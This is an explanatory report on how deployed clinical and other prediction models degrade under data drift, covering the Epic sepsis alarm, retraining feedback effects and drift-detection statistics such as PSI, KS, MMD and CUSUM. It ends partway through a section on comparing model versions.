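Epic Systems supplies electronic health records software to many American hospitals, and the software includes a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. According to MedCity News (2021), the model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

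In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attributed the spurious alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which is a change in P(x). They also wrote that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which is a change in P(y|x). A fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection was now often a sign of the virus.

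In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the nurses' impression matched the number of alerts. They collected scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
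| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| +1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| +2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| +3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| +5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The nurses were right that there were more alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. They pointed out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, which could explain why a higher share of patients had alerts.

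Cancellations alone could have raised the share to only about 14% (953 original alerts among 6,634 patients), even if none of the missing patients had been setting off alerts. The rest of the rise to 21% must have come from different patients or from more alerts for similar ones. Many of those alerts may have been for people in danger, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care. But even a correct alert could be of little use if it sent staff to a procedure designed for bacterial sepsis.

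The model also had a problem that predated the pandemic. Researchers at Michigan had tested it on almost 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, cites a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, or about seven false alerts for every correct one. According to MedCity News, a possible reason is that Epic had used hospital billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had set its onset at the time the clinician intervened. A model trained on such labels may partly detect that doctors have already noticed the illness.

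The poor accuracy and the shutdown need separate explanations, although DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributed both to dataset shift. The alarm was already missing cases in 2018, before COVID-19, and a long-standing weakness cannot by itself explain the jump in alerts in March 2020. Whether accuracy also fell during the pandemic is unknown. A hospital can switch an alarm off until an unusual period ends, but an alarm that was inaccurate to begin with will still be inaccurate when the hospital switches it back on.

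Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second is trained locally and uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the model on almost 32,000 hospital stays. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases but still gave six false alerts for every true one. Its area under the curve (AUC) was nevertheless 0.86. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It does not account for how common the condition is, and only 3.3% of these stays involved sepsis.

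### Slow decline without a shock

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) looked for declining model performance in datasets chosen to have no abrupt changes like those the pandemic caused. They applied four standard types of model (penalised linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks) to 32 datasets, which covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares. They required each model to predict well at the start.

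For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the preceding year and tested it on data from some later date. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

relative error = mean squared error at a given age ÷ mean squared error when new

A value of 1 means the squared error has not changed, and 2 means it has doubled. Vela and colleagues reported degradation in 91% of pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In a third pattern, the typical error stayed low but the spread widened, so individual predictions became increasingly unreliable while the average still looked good.

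The paper gives no cut-off for what counted as degradation in the 91% figure, so the figure may include slight increases in error along with explosive ones. In a separate calculation, the researchers treated a model as accurate while its relative error stayed below 2. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover airports or shares, so they are less varied than their number suggests. All the models predicted a number from a table of data, and none was a language model. The result is good evidence that a model can get worse in apparently calm conditions, but it does not estimate how many deployed AI systems will.

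Vela and colleagues also found evidence that the same drift can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while linear regression stayed accurate. Model design can make such differences predictable. A standard random forest, for instance, cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data, so it will fail on a share price that keeps climbing. Vela and colleagues argued that data drift cannot fully explain ageing, but this goes too far if drift has its usual statistical meaning, a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. A fixed model's expected error depends only on that distribution, so it cannot change unless the distribution does, even if a chart of the outcomes looks stable.

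*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a later study, gives a better idea of what decline means in use. The study replayed about 409,000 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between 2018 and 2024, with a model that estimated each child's probability of admission from the information available at triage. Adding up the probabilities gives a forecast of beds, so three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 beds. The study compared a model that was never retrained with versions retrained at intervals from a week to three years.

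The unretrained model's forecast was off by an average of 2.7 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 by 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day from its emergency department. Its AUC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. AUC depends on how the model ranks children by their likelihood of needing a bed, and the ranking was still fairly good even though the probabilities had become too low. A team that monitored AUC alone would have seen a modest decline while the average forecast error almost quadrupled. The largest changes coincided with Western Australia's main wave of COVID-19 in early 2022.

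The average error over the five years was 2.6 beds with weekly retraining and 2.7 with monthly retraining. Longer intervals gave worse results, although retraining every six months did slightly better than every three. One hospital's data isn't enough to determine the best interval for others. The study was also a simulation on old records, so no prediction influenced a doctor. This limitation is common, and *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* described performance in live clinical settings as understudied.

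### When a model changes what it predicts

When staff act on a model's warnings, they can also change the data later used to retrain it. If an alarm goes off and doctors treat the patient successfully, the record shows someone with dangerous readings who came to no harm. If the hospital retrains the model on such records, the new version will rate those readings as less dangerous, because the data do not distinguish a harmless sign from a dangerous one that doctors treated in time.

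Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this feedback a mathematical form. They wrote D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people use a model with parameters θ. Retraining on the latest data then means choosing

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on cases from D(θₜ)

where the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, which makes it the best fit to the data that its own use produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all when each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce. The two are not the same in general.

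A small example shows how retraining behaves. On a hypothetical ward, 40% of patients with a certain set of readings would deteriorate without extra care. The staff give more care when the predicted risk is higher, and each percentage point of predicted risk prevents half a point of deterioration:

actual rate = 40% − 0.5 × predicted rate

The first model correctly learns the untreated rate and predicts 40%. Staff respond, and only 20% of patients deteriorate. The hospital retrains, the model predicts 20%, staff relax, and 30% deteriorate. With further retraining, the predictions go to 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually settle at about 26.7%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

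If the staff's response were twice as strong, the predictions would never settle. Staff would respond to a prediction of 40% by preventing every case. The retrained model would then predict zero, staff would give no extra care, and 40% would deteriorate again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges when the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the shape of the loss function. With squared error, retraining converges in this example if each additional percentage point of predicted risk leads staff to prevent less than one percentage point of deterioration.

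The method of retraining also matters. If the ward with the stronger response trained on all its past records instead of only the latest batch, it would average 0% and 40% and predict 20%. Exactly 20% would then deteriorate, and the predictions would stop swinging. In a much more general result of this kind, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) connects stability to low regret without the earlier conditions. An algorithm has low regret if its total loss stays close to that of the best single model in hindsight. Generative models trained on their own output raise a related problem. According to the review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), retraining them converges if the share of generated material in the training data is small enough.

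A stable model may still be bad for patients. In the first version of the example, the stable model is accurate, and 26.7% of patients deteriorate. If the hospital had kept the original model, its prediction of 40% would have looked badly wrong, but only 20% would have deteriorated. Retraining for accuracy therefore causes nearly seven more patients in every hundred to deteriorate.

One solution is to predict what would happen without the model, which in the example means continuing to predict 40%. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that such a prediction can remain stable under retraining, given certain assumptions, though it does not minimise the error on observed outcomes. The untreated risk is hard to estimate once nearly everyone at high risk receives treatment, so a hospital needs data from before deployment or a sound estimate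 of the treatment's effect.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look better. If a model predicts that certain patients will die and doctors withdraw their treatment, more of those patients will die, and the records will match the predictions. Retraining on those records will then strengthen the error. Measuring accuracy does not protect against this, because measured accuracy rises along with the harm.

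### How much damage one retraining can do

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated these effects with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome and measured its specificity, the share of other patients it did not flag.

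A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. With a loss in that range, a model that had wrongly flagged 200 of every 1,000 survivors would then wrongly flag about 270 to 510.

One model can also spoil the data for another. In the second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury and then developed a new one to predict deaths. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the new model was developed on altered records and lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%. A team that monitors only its own model could miss the cause, which may be a model that another department introduced.

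The size of these simulated losses depends on assumptions about behaviour and treatment that hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data. But the direction of the effect follows from the mechanism. Vaid and colleagues concluded that no updating method seemed to work in every setting.

### When to retrain

Retraining rescued the Perth model but damaged the intensive-care models because the changes in their data had different sources. In Perth, the change came from outside the model, the labels were reliable, and staff never saw the predictions. A live bed forecast might stay close to those conditions, because it is meant to tell managers how many beds to prepare, not which child to admit. A sepsis alarm is further from them the better it works, because its warnings lead to treatment that changes the outcomes recorded in the data.

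Retraining can also help a group for whom a model's poor performance is hidden by the average. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model called REACH VET to find patients at high risk of suicide. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes a version retrained only on patients involved in the legal system. The share of cases missed in this group fell by almost two percentage points, and an estimated five more of these patients would receive care each month. Prediction improved for suicide attempts but not for deaths. The programme offers extra care to the patients it flags, so its records may contain some of the same feedback.

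Retraining is usually the wrong repair when the problem is in the data. A sepsis model retrained on billing codes will reproduce the billing practice, including any jump in sepsis codes that a new payment rule caused. Researchers fixed the intensive-care model that failed after the switch in software by changing how its inputs were represented, which let it work with both systems.

Retraining can also fit a model to temporary conditions. A hospital that retrained its sepsis alarm on patients from April 2020 would have fitted the model to wards without elective surgery, and would have had to undo this when operations resumed. Short training periods create a similar problem with seasons. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather instead of a full year, its errors rose and fell more strongly with the seasons and reached higher peaks. But longer training periods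 include more cases from conditions that no longer exist.

Where predictions influence outcomes, Vaid's group recommends that developers simulate the planned updating strategy at each site before using it, and that hospitals track how and when predictions affect decisions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* adds that the group wants health systems to identify the individual patients affected. A hospital can then exclude those patients from retraining or adjust for their treatment. Excluding them removes mostly high-risk patients, whom the model most needs to recognise. The hospital could instead withhold predictions for a random sample of patients and train on that sample, but if the alerts work, some of those patients will come to harm that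 an alert would have prevented. Either way, tracking has to begin on the first day of use, because an ordinary medical record shows that a doctor gave antibiotics but seldom whether an alert prompted the decision.

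## Detecting drift before outcomes are known

Even a hospital that tracks every alert has to wait to learn which ones were right. Doctors may need days to confirm or rule out sepsis, and nobody ever records the correct urgency level for most of the triage assistant's suggestions. Drift detectors look for signs of trouble in the information already available, and they differ mainly in what information they need. The 2025 review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* notes that methods tracking the error rate measure performance directly but need labels. Methods that compare old and new data work without labels but may flag changes that don't affect performance.

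### Comparing one reading at a time

The population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to monitor credit scores, needs only the inputs. It sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share of cases at release with its share now. If bin *i* held a share pᵢ at release and holds qᵢ now,

PSI = sum over all bins of (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

A bin adds nothing if its share has stayed the same, and a positive amount if the share has moved in either direction. Suppose an emergency department's patients have become older:

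| Age group | Share at release | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| 40 to 75 | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Over 75 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |

Practitioners usually call a PSI of 0.1 a moderate change and 0.2 a large one, and set the alarm at one of these values. Both thresholds are conventions and do not measure harm. This shift has a PSI of 0.10, but it can raise or lower a model's overall error rate, depending on which groups the model gets wrong most often. If the model's error rate is 2% for the youngest group, 5% for the middle group and 20% for the oldest, the shift raises the overall rate from 6.5% to about 8.5%. If the rates for the youngest and oldest groups are swapped, the shift lowers the overall rate from about 12% to about 9%.

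PSI also rises by chance when there are few cases. With ten bins and a large baseline, its average value is about 9 ÷ *n* for *n* new cases, even if nothing has changed. For 50 cases that is 0.18, just below the upper mark.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test takes the number of cases into account. It uses one numerical reading, such as age, and compares the share of patients at or below each value at release with the share now. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The usual rule is to raise an alarm if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. With a large baseline, this means a gap above roughly 1.36 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of current patients.

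In the table, the gap at age 40 is 15 percentage points. With 200 new patients, the limit is about 10 points, so the test raises an alarm. With 50 patients, the limit is 19 points, so the test misses the change. With 6,000 patients, the limit is under 2 points, so the test will also flag changes too small to matter.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard 14-column dataset of personal incomes. Each day's cases came from the same data as the baseline, so every alarm was false. The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs.

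| Cases per day | PSI above 0.2 | KS test at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

When Singh then made the people in the data gradually older, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days. The PSI result agrees with the arithmetic above, at least for the smallest batches. The KS figures are harder to interpret. A 5% test should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, so Singh evidently ran a stricter test than the 5% label implies. Singh also reports that a correction for multiple testing substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list identical counts with and without it.

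Singh changed one column in one dataset. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a broader test, which injects known changes into seven real datasets and scores 14 detectors on how reliably and how soon they respond. It also proposes choosing each detector's settings on datasets other than the one used to score it. This matters because deployers have to choose settings before they know what the drift will look like.

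PSI and the KS test both check one variable at a time, so they can miss a change in how variables relate to each other. For example, if older patients' pulses fall while younger patients' pulses rise, the overall distribution of pulses may look the same as before.

### Comparing images and text

An X-ray or a typed question has no single reading to sort. A monitor can first use a neural network to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. It can then compare the old and new sets with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which applies the statistic to the problem of fabricated answers from language models, gives a definition that amounts to this:

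MMD² = average similarity of two old items + average similarity of two new items − 2 × average similarity of an old item and a new one

If pairs of old messages have an average similarity of 0.60, pairs of new messages 0.62, and pairs with one of each 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.12. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. To test whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the monitor shuffles the messages between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.12 or more.

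MMD tests all the columns together, so it can detect new combinations of familiar values, but it can miss a change in a single column. In Singh's experiment, MMD with default settings almost never detected an increase of up to 20 years in people's ages, because the other 13 columns had not changed.

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) aims to detect attempts to copy a model by sending it many queries. Each query may look ordinary, so the detector compares a whole window of traffic with normal traffic, using a threshold set on harmless windows to keep false alarms rare. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) takes embeddings from the language model itself to avoid the biases of a separate embedding model. It also uses perplexity, which measures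 how poorly a language model that represents the old prompts predicts the new ones. *ASK-NN* (2026) proposes a test based on nearest neighbours. A deployer can also apply such tests to a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, which may reveal that the provider has changed the model without notice.

General tests of this kind would have missed the influx of parents using the medicine assistant, because a sample of 1,000 messages would usually contain no question about a child. A simple search of all messages for mentions of children would have shown a fortyfold rise. Once a deployer has named an activation condition, it should count how often that condition occurs and keep the general tests for changes nobody thought of.

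### Chest X-rays and the meaning of an alarm

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on about 239,000 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They used a classifier that detects 14 findings, such as pneumonia. For each image, they combined an embedding with the classifier's outputs, then used MMD to compare batches of 500 images from different months. During the first wave of COVID-19, the monitor detected drift after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC stayed roughly level.

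Kore and colleagues concluded that performance is a poor proxy for drift. This is partly true by definition, since harmless drift does not reduce performance. But the steady AUC does not prove that this drift was harmless. The 14 findings did not include COVID-19, so failing to recognise it could not lower the classifier's score. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and a new disease could affect that software too. Averaging over the 14 findings also hid some changes in performance. When the researchers changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

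The researchers also created artificial drift by adding patients from one group to batches of 4,000 images. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to set off the combined monitor, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65. This difference, which the researchers could not explain, means that a monitor may protect some groups of patients much better than others. Detection also depended heavily on batch size. The monitor detected a 40% increase in men with batches of 4,000 images but never with batches of 500, and a small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

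Drift can also make accuracy checks misleading. Suppose a clinic reviews 90 men and 10 women every month, to match the patient mix at release, and the model gets 5% of men and 20% of women wrong. The review gives an error rate of 6.5%. If 90% of patients are now women, the true rate is 18.5%, but the review will still give 6.5% until someone changes the sample. This is a good reason to monitor inputs even where labels are available. Kore and colleagues give a similar example.

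Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed that a drift monitor can correctly detect a change that has no effect on a model's errors. A neural network turns an X-ray into an internal representation, and a final layer turns that into predictions. The researchers altered the representations of 2,000 X-rays only in ways that the final layer ignores, so every prediction stayed the same. An MMD monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while one on the outputs raised none.

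Badea and colleagues then distorted the images in 30 ways, for example with blur, noise or rotation. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To see which signals could predict harm, they measured how much each distortion worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor, with a typical error less than half that of assuming every distortion did average harm. For losses in AUC, however, the representation signal did best, so the right signal depends on which kind of harm matters.

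Both classifiers had average AUCs (0.73 and 0.71) below the 0.75 minimum that the researchers had set in advance, but the researchers disclosed this and used them anyway. Two further networks with AUCs of about 0.77 showed the same separation between detectable change and harm. The distortions were artificial, so the 97% and 52% do not predict how often such monitors would raise an alarm in a hospital. The experiment still suggests different first responses to the two alarms. Staff might start with the scanner and the image processing if only the representation has changed, and should also review recent predictions if the outputs have changed.

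### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given 90% are right about 90% of the time. The average confidence of a calibrated model therefore estimates its accuracy without labels. If the model is 90% confident in 600 cases and 70% confident in 400, its expected accuracy is 82%. If the next month it is 90% confident in 400 cases and 70% confident in 600, the estimate falls to 78%. The deployer can set an alarm for a drop of, say, three points from the baseline.

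This works while the model's confidence continues to match its chance of being right. Write c(x) for its confidence on input x and a(x) for the actual chance that its answer is correct:

estimated accuracy = sum of P(x) × c(x)

actual accuracy = sum of P(x) × a(x)

If only the mix of inputs P(x) changes, both sums move together. Concept drift changes a(x), but an unchanged model gives the same c(x). In the beta-blocker example, the triage assistant's confidence for patients with a normal pulse would stay the same, so the estimate would hardly move while the error rate for older patients nearly doubled.

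A change in the mix of inputs can also make the method's estimate wrong if the model is calibrated only on average. Suppose that, when the model is 90% confident, it is right for 91% of adults and 60% of children. If very few of these cases are children, overall accuracy is close to 90%. If children become a fifth of them, accuracy falls to about 85%, but the estimate stays at 90%.

Deployers can sometimes detect more without labels if they accept an assumption about the kind of change, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies the case in which a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. Take the earlier sepsis alarm, which flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. The share of patients it flags is then

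10% + 0.7 × share with sepsis

If the flagged share falls from 17% to 11.4%, sepsis must have fallen from 10% of patients to 2%. This can be calculated without diagnosing any cases, but only if the model keeps flagging 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. In spring 2020, when fevers often came from a virus, Michigan's extra alerts would have made the calculation overestimate sepsis.

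### Why a daily test raises false alarms

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs. If a hospital tests each day's new patients separately and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm after *t* days is 1 − 0.95ᵗ. That is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90 days. Over a year the hospital can expect about 18 false alarms. If it tests 14 unrelated readings every day, it has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm on any single day.

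The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Fourteen readings a day for a year make 5,110 tests, so each test can raise an alarm only for a result that chance would produce about once in 100,000 tries. A test this strict will miss moderate drift. The correction also requires a fixed number of tests, which a system with no planned end date doesn't have.

Each day, the hospital might instead re-test all the data collected since release. False alarms still build up, but more slowly, because each day's test mostly reuses the previous day's data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that the usual correction ignores this overlap and is therefore too conservative.

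### Tracking errors as labels arrive

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated checks. It adds up small excesses until they become convincing. Suppose experienced nurses re-judge 40 of the triage assistant's cases every day. At the usual error rate of 5% they find two errors a day on average, and if the rate doubled they would find four. The hospital takes the midpoint, three, and updates a running score:

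new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + today's errors − 3)

It investigates when the score reaches 5. If the nurses find 2, 4, 5, 2 and 6 errors on five successive days, the score goes 0, 1, 3, 2, 5, which triggers an investigation on the fifth day. Good days lower the score, but never below zero, so a long good period cannot delay a later warning.

With these settings and a true error rate of 5%, a false alarm occurs about once every 237 days on average. If the error rate doubles, the warning comes after about five days. If the hospital instead investigated any day with seven or more errors, it would have a similar rate of false alarms, about one every 295 days, but would take ten days on average to notice the doubling. These figures assume that the daily samples are independent and that the nurses finish their reviews the same day. Any delay in labeling delays the warning by the same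 amount.

CUSUM can also track a quantity that needs no labels, such as the share of patients who are children. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) runs it on inputs. The researchers had to generate substitute labels for two other detectors in the comparison, which monitor the error rate. Like PSI, CUSUM cannot detect concept drift from inputs alone.

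Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for harmful changes that a deployer can check after every case. The deployer first decides how much extra error is tolerable. It then calculates two bounds:

1. From the release tests, an upper bound on the original error rate.
2. From the labels that have arrived since, a lower bound on the error rate in use, which it updates with each new label.

The test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the error rate in use exceeds the upper bound on the error rate at release plus the tolerance. If the hospital found 5% errors in 2,000 cases at release, the upper bound is about 6%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the test raises an alarm once the hospital can be confident that the rate in use is above 8%.

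An ordinary confidence bound is valid for only one look at the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas use time-uniform bounds, which remain valid however often the data are checked. If the error rate stays within the tolerance, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, however long the test runs and even if the data keep drifting. These bounds are wider, so the warning comes later. If the error rate rose to 12% on the first day, a single test would need about 250 labels to establish that it was above 8%, and the time-uniform test would need more.

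The lower bound applies to the average error rate since monitoring began, so a good history can hide a recent decline. If the assistant's error rate was 5% over 10,000 patients and then rose to 12%, the average would not pass 8% until after another 7,500 patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution that starts a new test at every point in time and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This method guarantees a limit on how often false alarms occur, but no longer on the chance of ever having one. Small changes are still slow to detect under any such scheme. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in loss.

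Two later methods are designed to work with fewer labels or none. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) replaces true errors with estimates from a second model. According to Badea and colleagues, the method uses old labelled cases to learn which estimates reliably indicate a large error, then monitors how often such cases appear. Amoukou and colleagues report good detection and control of false alarms on real datasets, even with imperfect error estimates. But because the second model learned from past cases what an error looks like, it cannot detect when the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same.

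Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on their X-rays, and it did poorly. They did not treat this as evidence against the original method, because their second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors. Before relying on estimated errors, a deployer should measure how much of the variation its own second model explains on its own data.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones. The general idea is to use the true labels to correct the machine's bias. Suppose an automatic grader finds errors in 4% of 6,000 cases. Nurses then check a random sample of 200 of those cases and find errors in 7%, while the grader finds errors in 4% of the same sample. The grader's rate is 3 percentage points too low in the sample,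 so the corrected estimate for all the cases is 4% + 3% = 7%. Because some of the true labels are new, this approach can detect concept drift, which a method based only on old labels cannot.

### Inferring where the risk comes from

A deployer that receives an alarm still has to find the cause. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that would continuously estimate the source of the risk and act on that estimate. It divides an AI system's risk into the parts that come from its datasets, hardware and models. Nobody can observe these parts directly, so CENTRY represents each as a slowly changing hidden variable. A fourth, fast-changing variable accounts for ordinary variation between interactions.

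The paper calls these variables "latent" in the statistical sense, meaning that they must be inferred from other data, not that they are dormant. A latent variable in CENTRY may represent a risk that is already causing harm. CENTRY could not infer a hazard that is dormant because its activation condition never occurs, since that hazard leaves no trace in the interactions.

In each cycle, CENTRY predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual interaction is, infers which hidden variables could explain it, and updates its model. The surprise is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability CENTRY assigned to the actual interaction. CENTRY can also intervene, for example by switching off a data source.

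Banerjee and Raju work through an example with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. When asked about a combination of two drugs, the assistant replies that no special review is needed and cites no source. CENTRY had given such an answer a probability of 4%, so the surprise is 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. CENTRY then calculates a 97.7% probability that the risk from the data is raised, compared with 1% for the hardware and 4% for the model. It disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. The predicted rating for data risk drops to 2%.

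Banerjee and Raju assumed all these numbers to illustrate the method, and they state that nobody has yet validated CENTRY experimentally on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. If 4% of answers are of the surprising kind in normal operation, as they assume, an assistant that handles 200 questions a day will produce about eight flags a day when nothing is wrong. In the paper, a flag is only a reason to investigate, but someone would still have to investigate each one. The intervention also cuts the risk rating from 97.7% to 2%, but lowers the predicted chance of another such answer only from 4% to 3.9%.

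One of the paper's many theorems limits the expected delay before CENTRY detects a lasting change. It assumes that the monitor is given the new behaviour of the hidden variable from the moment it changes, but in a real deployment the monitor would have to infer that behaviour. Other results require each component to affect the system's behaviour in a distinguishable way. This may not be true, because a bad document and a weak model can produce the same wrong answer. Human oversight is not one of the three components, so if nurses stopped checking suggestions, CENTRY could at best attribute the effect to something else.

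The proposal addresses a real gap, because an alarm from PSI or a sequential test does little to help find the cause. Banerjee and Raju sensibly suggest starting with an experiment that degrades one component on purpose, to see whether its rating rises while the others stay the same. Until someone reports such a test, a deployer has no evidence that CENTRY's ratings can be trusted, let alone used to switch off parts of a system.

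### Choosing a method

The delay before labels arrive and the number of cases rule out many of the options.

| When labels arrive | Cases | Main method | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within days | Hundreds a week or more | CUSUM or a sequential test on errors, run separately for important groups | A decline in a group that nobody has separated out |
| After weeks or months | Hundreds a week or more | Counts of named conditions, drift tests on inputs and outputs, and a small expert-reviewed sample | Concept drift too slight to show in a small sample |
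| Never | Hundreds a week or more | The same, with the expert sample as the only direct measure of accuracy | Errors that the experts share |
| At any time | A few a week | Expert review of every case, and counts over long periods | Moderate changes, for months |

The more harm a missed rise in errors could do, the more sensitive the alarm should be. At 200 patients a day, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% means ten more wrong suggestions daily. The CUSUM warns about five days sooner than the rule of seven errors in a day, which prevents about 50 wrong suggestions. If nurses catch four in five, ten of the 50 would have affected a patient's place in the queue. The hospital can compare that harm with the work of one unnecessary investigation every eight months. If the investigation takes an afternoon and the errors could be fatal, the hospital should lower the alarm level and accept more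 false alarms.

A doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10% shows up in about 200 reviewed cases, but a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes roughly 8,000. If an error is that rare and a single one could kill someone, waiting for errors to accumulate is unacceptable, so the deployer should focus on counting how often the activation condition occurs.

Before relying on a detector, a deployer can test it on past records. Alarms during a stable period are false, so counting them gives the false alarm rate. The deployer can then add a known change, such as more children or a missing oxygen reading, and count the days until the detector raises an alarm. To simulate concept drift, the deployer has to change the labels instead, and a detector that looks only at inputs will not detect the change.

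## Checking updates to the model and its instructions

A monitor that compares old and new inputs cannot detect an update to the model, because the same kinds of patients keep arriving while the answers change. The deployer needs a separate check whenever someone replaces the model, edits its instructions or alters the software that runs it.

### New errors behind a better average

Suppose the hospital's supplier offers a new version of the triage assistant. The hospital runs both versions on the same 1,000 past cases and finds that accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%.

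| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

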